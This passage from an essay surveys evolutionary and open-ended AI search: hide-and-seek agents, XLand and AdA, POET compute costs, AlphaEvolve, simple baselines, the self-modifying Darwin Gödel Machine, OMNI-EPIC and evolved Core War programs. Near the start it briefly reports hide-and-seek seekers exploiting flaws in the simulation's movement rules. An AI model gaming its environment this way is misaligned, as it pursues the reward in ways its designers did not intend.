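Agents that did not evolve also provide evidence about environments. In 2019 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders earned points when no seeker could see them, seekers earned points when they could see a hider, and neither team was rewarded for using objects.

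Over hundreds of millions of games, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. The seekers learned to climb in with ramps, so the hiders began locking the ramps in place first. The seekers then learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter, exploiting how the simulation handled movement. Finally, the hiders learned to lock every box before the seekers could use it.

The objects stayed the same throughout, but each new strategy made different uses of them worthwhile. This supports the view that other agents can supply lasting pressure if the world allows enough ways to respond. But the agents didn't become very general. When the researchers retrained them on five new tasks, such as remembering where objects were and building to a plan, experience of hide-and-seek gave them a small advantage on only three.

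DeepMind's XLand, introduced in 2021, varied the goals as well. It generated three-dimensional worlds and games in which agents might have to find an object, keep it away from a rival or put two objects together. Each agent in the final stage had trained on 3.4 million different tasks over 200 billion time steps. It could make progress on most games it had not trained on, including forms of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. The agents learned their behavior by reinforcement learning, but the system also used a form of selection, which copied better agents over worse ones and altered their training settings.

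In 2023 DeepMind trained AdA, a larger agent with a memory of its recent attempts, on a more complex version of XLand. AdA could work out a new task's hidden rules by trial and error, and improved within minutes, about as fast as human players. It did this without changes to its connections, so training had produced a network with its own way of learning. Agents trained on a larger pool of tasks adapted better to new ones. As in POET, training focused on tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard.

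This goes further than Gupta and colleagues' result, because a varied environment improved how the controller learned, not just how easy the body was to control. But people designed the objects, rules and types of goal from which XLand built its tasks. Reinforcement learning also gets information from many moments in an agent's life, whereas a genetic algorithm may get only one score at the end. Evolving an agent like AdA in the same environment might therefore take far more computation than training AdA did.

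*Kinetix*, published in 2025 by Michael Matthews and colleagues, used reinforcement learning to train an agent on tens of millions of generated tasks in a two-dimensional world of shapes, joints and motors. The agent could then solve some human-designed tasks it had never seen. With a little more training, it also solved some that agents starting from scratch could not, much as POET had with its obstacle courses.

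Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, can practise in worlds generated by Genie 3. It uses the language model Gemini to understand instructions and reason about what to do, so its abilities come partly from human writing. It is therefore weak evidence of what an agent that starts with no knowledge could learn from a rich world.

### How small these runs are

POET's published settings are detailed enough for the cost formula. A run had up to 25,200 iterations with 20 courses, and each training step tested 512 altered agents for up to 2,000 time steps. The network has 2,720 connections, which take 5,440 FLOP per time step. Training the agents therefore took at most

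$$25{,}200 \times 20 \times 512 \times 2{,}000 \times 5{,}440 \approx 2.8 \times 10^{15}\text{ FLOP}$$

for the controllers. Transfers add a surprising amount. Each of the 19,000 replacement attempts could involve 19 agents and a training step for each, or about 180 million further tests. That raises the total to around 5 × 10^15 FLOP. The evolution anchor of 10^41 FLOP, which also counts only brains, is 2 × 10^25 times larger.

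The simulated world probably took much more computation than the controllers. The hardware sets a rough upper limit on the total. POET ran on 256 processor cores for about ten days, so if each core could perform 10^10 FLOP/s, the whole run took at most about 2 × 10^18 FLOP. The table uses the same speed for Gupta and colleagues' cores.

| Run | What it tested | Most computation it could have used (FLOP) | How many times larger the evolution anchor is |
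|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's creatures | About 24,000 designs | 4 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^27 |
| Gupta and colleagues | 4,000 bodies, each with 5 million steps of learning | 7 × 10^17 | 1.5 × 10^23 |
| POET | About 440 million trials of one body | 2 × 10^18 | 5 × 10^22 |

Training Grok 4 took more than 200 million times as much computation as a POET run, so these experiments, like those with self-replicating programs, don't rule out success on a much larger scale. But a larger run of the original POET would mostly have wasted the extra computation, since its courses had only a few kinds of obstacle and its agents had only one body. A larger run would also need an environment with more for agents to discover.

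Each POET iteration took about 34 seconds, even though no agent lived longer than 2,000 time steps. At that rate, the 6 × 10^8 generations assumed earlier for animal evolution would take about 650 years.

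## Evolutionary search guided by language models

Avida and POET made random mutations, without information about which changes were likely to help. In recent years researchers have let a language model propose the changes instead. The model reads a program and writes an altered version, a test scores it, and versions that score well become parents. The model's parameters stay fixed, unlike in evolution strategies, which tune them.

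### Informed mutations

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google DeepMind's system of the same name, gives a simple example. A language model receives a program that trains an image classifier and writes an edit with several changes. One change replaces the training method Adam with AdamW and adds the setting "weight_decay=1e-4", which discourages large parameters.

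A search that mutated single characters would have great trouble adding that setting. It has 18 characters, including its comma, and almost any part of it alone would stop the program from running, so the search would face a very wide fitness valley. With 100 characters to choose from, a random string of that length has a one in 10^36 chance of being right. Mutating whole instructions helps greatly, but good programs can still be extremely rare, as they were in AutoML-Zero. AdamW appears often in the text that language models learn from, so a model can propose the whole change at once.

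More capable language models reduce the number of samples the search needs. Novikov and colleagues report that FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system with small language models, used millions of samples, while AlphaEvolve needs only thousands. AlphaEvolve can therefore use tests that take around 100 hours of computing each, whereas FunSearch's tests had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor.

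### How AlphaEvolve works

The user supplies a program that scores solutions automatically and a first solution, which can be very crude, and marks the parts of the code that may change. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a parent program from a database, along with some other programs to serve as inspiration.
2. Write a prompt containing these programs, their scores and any background the user has supplied.
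3. Ask a language model for changes to the parent. A fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, writes many of the proposals, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro writes occasional better ones.
4. Apply the changes and test the new program, starting with easy tests so that bad programs fail cheaply.
5. Store the program and its scores in the database.

The database keeps different kinds of program in partly separate populations, so one early success doesn't crowd out the rest. Including several programs in the prompt lets the model combine their ideas, much as crossover combines genomes.

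The best-known result is AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4-by-4 grids of numbers, which needs 48 multiplications and works for complex numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice over, needs 49. Methods with fewer multiplications already existed, but unlike AlphaEvolve's, they don't extend to larger grids by repetition. AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for such methods, rather than the method itself. It started with a standard gradient-based program and improved it through 15 successive mutations.

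Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution on about 75 percent and beat it on about 20 percent. Some of the gains were tiny, such as lowering one bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924. In Google's data centers, an evolved rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources on average. Another evolved program made a calculation used to train Gemini 23 percent faster, which cut total training time by 1 percent.

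As a control, the researchers gave the language model the same initial program every time, so it could not build on earlier successes. With the same computing budget, this did worse than evolutionary search on both tasks they tried, matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one.

People also did much of the work. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the open problems behind the new results and advised on how to formulate them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions.

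### Comparison with plain sampling

AlphaEvolve's code is not public, but open-source systems have followed it. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a larger study of AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems, lists OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve among them. *CodeEvolve* (2025) introduces another, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. The general approach therefore works outside Google, though it is less clear whether it needs much evolution.

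Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods. The first asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The second asks for a batch of programs, shows the model a random selection of those that ran without errors, and asks for another batch. It doesn't favor programs with better scores. Each method had $20 to spend on each of nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, enough for 500 to 800 generations of ShinkaEvolve. These are five of the results:

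| Problem | Better result | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent programs | Successive batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Circle packing | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
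| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

Independent programs matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and successive batches did so on six. The simple methods were also competitive with specialised systems in machine-learning competitions and on difficult optimisation problems. Gideoni did part of this work as an intern at Sakana AI, the company that developed ShinkaEvolve, so the comparison is unlikely to be biased against it. But ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem because runs were expensive.

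How people set up a problem mattered more than the search method. When Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the uncertainty inequality, all three methods improved the bound from 0.3521 to 0.3482, about 20 times the improvement AlphaEvolve had made with the old formulation. Expert advice in the prompt also mattered. ShinkaEvolve reached its best published circle packing in all three runs with the advice and in one of three without it.

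The kissing number is the main exception. AlphaEvolve's 593 beat the previous record by one, while every $20 search fell far short. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge, so the gap may not be due to its evolutionary method. But AlphaEvolve's own control experiment suggests that building on earlier programs helps on this problem. Gideoni and colleagues expect their conclusions to hold for larger budgets. They cite later work by George Tsoukalas and colleagues, in which a very simple system rivalled AlphaEvolve at proving open mathematical statements and each experiment cost hundreds of dollars.

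### An agent that rewrites its own code

In the 2000s Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests changes instead of requiring proof that they will help.

The system starts with one coding agent, a language model plus code that lets it run commands and edit files. In each iteration, the system picks a parent from an archive, favoring agents that score well and have few offspring. The parent examines records of its own failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code, which produces a new agent. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment, never changes.

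A run produced only 80 new agents but took about two weeks, because each agent had to attempt dozens of programming tasks. The best score on a subset of SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 percent. The evolved agents had better editing tools and chose the best of several attempts at a task. These changes also helped when the agents ran on other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19 percent of the tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 percent.

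On Polyglot, a coding test in several programming languages, the best agent scored 38 percent on the 50 tasks used during the search but 30.7 percent on the full set. The original agent scored about 14 percent on both. A drop like this is likely whenever a search picks the highest of many noisy scores. Gideoni and colleagues found the same problem in other searches for agent designs, where asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer beat the evolved designs. The improvement on SWE-bench is too large to be mostly noise, since the standard error on 200 tasks is about 3.5 percentage points.

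Zhang and colleagues ran two controls. In one, the original agent made all the modifications, and progress soon slowed. In the other, the system always modified the latest working agent instead of choosing from the archive, so a bad change held back all later agents. Both did worse than the full system. The second control is a weak comparison because it can't return to the best agent found so far. Neither control tests plain repeated sampling.

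Several successors have changed how the search chooses or modifies agents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent partly by how well its descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its tools while working on a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents can also rewrite the procedure it uses to modify itself, and has improved in more than one field.

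### Writing new environments

POET could vary only the few kinds of obstacle its designers had given it. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) instead used language models to write each environment as a program, including the rule for rewarding the agent. A model first describes a new task in words, based on similar tasks that agents have already solved or failed. A model then turns the description into code for a physics simulator, and a check rejects tasks that aren't interestingly different from earlier ones. A simulated robot tries to learn the task by reinforcement learning. If it fails, a model can make the task easier.

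In a run of 200 iterations, the researchers skipped training and assumed that every task could be learned. The tasks spread from kicking a ball into a goal to crossing moving platforms and operating levers. The researchers also did five shorter runs that included training. In the one they describe in detail, robots learned 16 tasks and failed at six. The automatic judgements of success agreed with those of human volunteers 72.7 percent of the time.

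The system produced more varied tasks than versions without the archive or without the request for interesting tasks. It also solved more tasks that a language model judged interesting, and this number was still rising when the runs ended. But the second result was partly to be expected, because a language model's judgement both guided the search and helped to score it. *OMNI* (2023), which describes the system's predecessor, explains that the model's judgements of what is interesting come from data that people produced.

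This removes one of POET's limits, but Faldor and colleagues used a single simulator and trained a separate specialist for each task. They don't show that a wider range of environments produced a more general agent.

### Programs that fight one another

In Core War, programs called warriors share a circular memory of about 8,000 cells and try to make one another crash. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI language model, to write and mutate warriors. They first ran a separate search of 1,000 iterations against each of 294 human-written warriors.

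A single warrior written by the model without any search beat 1.7 percent of the human warriors on average. Eight attempts together beat 22.1 percent, and the evolved specialists together beat 89.1 percent. This comparison may overstate the benefit of evolution, because the searches produced about 294,000 candidates and the sampling control produced only eight. A single evolved warrior beat or tied with only 27.9 percent. Like Axelrod's first strategies, the specialists had adapted to a fixed opponent.

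The researchers then evolved warriors in rounds, pitting each new warrior against all the winners of earlier rounds. In 96 runs, warriors became better on average at fighting human-written programs they had not faced before, and one warrior beat about 80 percent of those programs. Using ten earlier winners as opponents instead of one reduced rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, by 77 percent.

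Over time, warriors from different runs behaved more alike, though their code stayed just as varied. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the separate evolution of eyes in insects and mammals. Changes within each run also became smaller, partly because each new opponent matters less as the list of old ones grows. The result is good evidence that varied opponents produce more general warriors, but the population seems to settle on a good strategy rather than keep evolving new forms.

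### Counting the language model

The earlier cost formula ignored the computation needed to mutate a genome, which is normally trivial. With a language model it can exceed the cost of the test, and someone must also have trained the model. The total becomes

$$\text{total FLOP} = \text{model training} + \text{candidates} \times (\text{FLOP per proposal} + \text{FLOP per test})$$

Google has not published the computation used to train the models behind AlphaEvolve, so these numbers are made up. Suppose the model has 10^11 parameters, took 10^25 FLOP to train, and reads or writes 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) for each proposal. At two FLOP per parameter per token, a proposal takes 2 × 10^15 FLOP. A difficult test might take 100 hours on a processor that performs 10^14 FLOP/s.

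| Part of the total | FLOP |
|---|---|
| 5,000 proposals | 10^19 |
| 5,000 difficult tests | 2 × 10^23 |
| Training the language model | 10^25 |
| Evolution anchor, for comparison | 10^41 |

If the tests take little computation, including the model's training raises the total about a millionfold. The search alone appears to use 22 orders of magnitude less computation than the evolution anchor, but the difference is only 16 orders of magnitude when training is included. A company that already has the model can reasonably ignore its training when deciding whether to run another search, but an estimate of how much computation produced the result has to include it.

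Even the larger total leaves out the computation that produced the training text. By Cotra's figures, the brains of seven billion people perform about 2 × 10^32 FLOP in a year, and the text contains discoveries that people made over many centuries. Those people were products of the same evolution whose computation the anchor estimates.

These experiments show that evolutionary search can improve programs with few candidates when a capable model proposes the changes and a computer can score the results. But much of the relevant intelligence is in the model before the first generation, so the experiments don't show intelligence evolving from a primitive start, and they provide little evidence about whether the evolution anchor is too high.

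### Whether further progress needs open-ended search

Jeff Clune, who worked on POET, OMNI-EPIC and the Darwin Gödel Machine, proposed in 2019 that researchers build "AI-generating algorithms". These would search for a learning system's design, the way it learns and the environments it learns in, so that people would not have to design each part. Biological evolution is a precedent for this approach. In support of it, Faldor and colleagues also argue that AI developers increasingly lack varied data more than they lack learning algorithms. A system that kept inventing suitable tasks could supply that data.

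Clune calls the ability to generate any possible learning environment "Darwin Completeness". Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that searching through all possible environments could take an impossible amount of computation, because most are trivial, repetitive or far too hard. Language models make the idea more practical by focusing the search on tasks that people would find interesting, though this could steer it away from useful tasks that people would overlook.

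Hughes and colleagues think superhuman intelligence must be open-ended, and they argue that developers can now build open-ended systems on top of models trained in the ordinary way. They attribute the recent surge in AI's general abilities mainly to training on internet-scale data. That surge is the best argument for the opposing view, that scaling up ordinary training is enough. No evolutionary system has come close to the general abilities of language models trained by gradient descent, and all four systems described here depend on such models. Zhang and colleagues say the underlying model's abilities limit their agent, which still fell short of the best commercial agents.

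Past results don't establish that the method that has gone further so far will keep working. AlphaEvolve's new multiplication method is evidence that search and testing can take a model beyond what it produces in a single attempt. But people gave AlphaEvolve a fixed goal, so its success supports automated search more than open-endedness. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive is more relevant to open-endedness, and the evidence for it would be stronger if it had beaten a search that always started from the best agent so far.

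Gideoni and colleagues call the open-endedness of present systems "confined" because people still choose the problem's formulation and scoring, which mattered most in their experiments. A stronger test would let a system change those as well, or retrain its own language model. Zhang and colleagues left retraining for future work because of the computation it would take. AlphaEvolve shortened Gemini's training by 1 percent, a small step in that direction, but halving the training time would take 69 successive improvements of that size.
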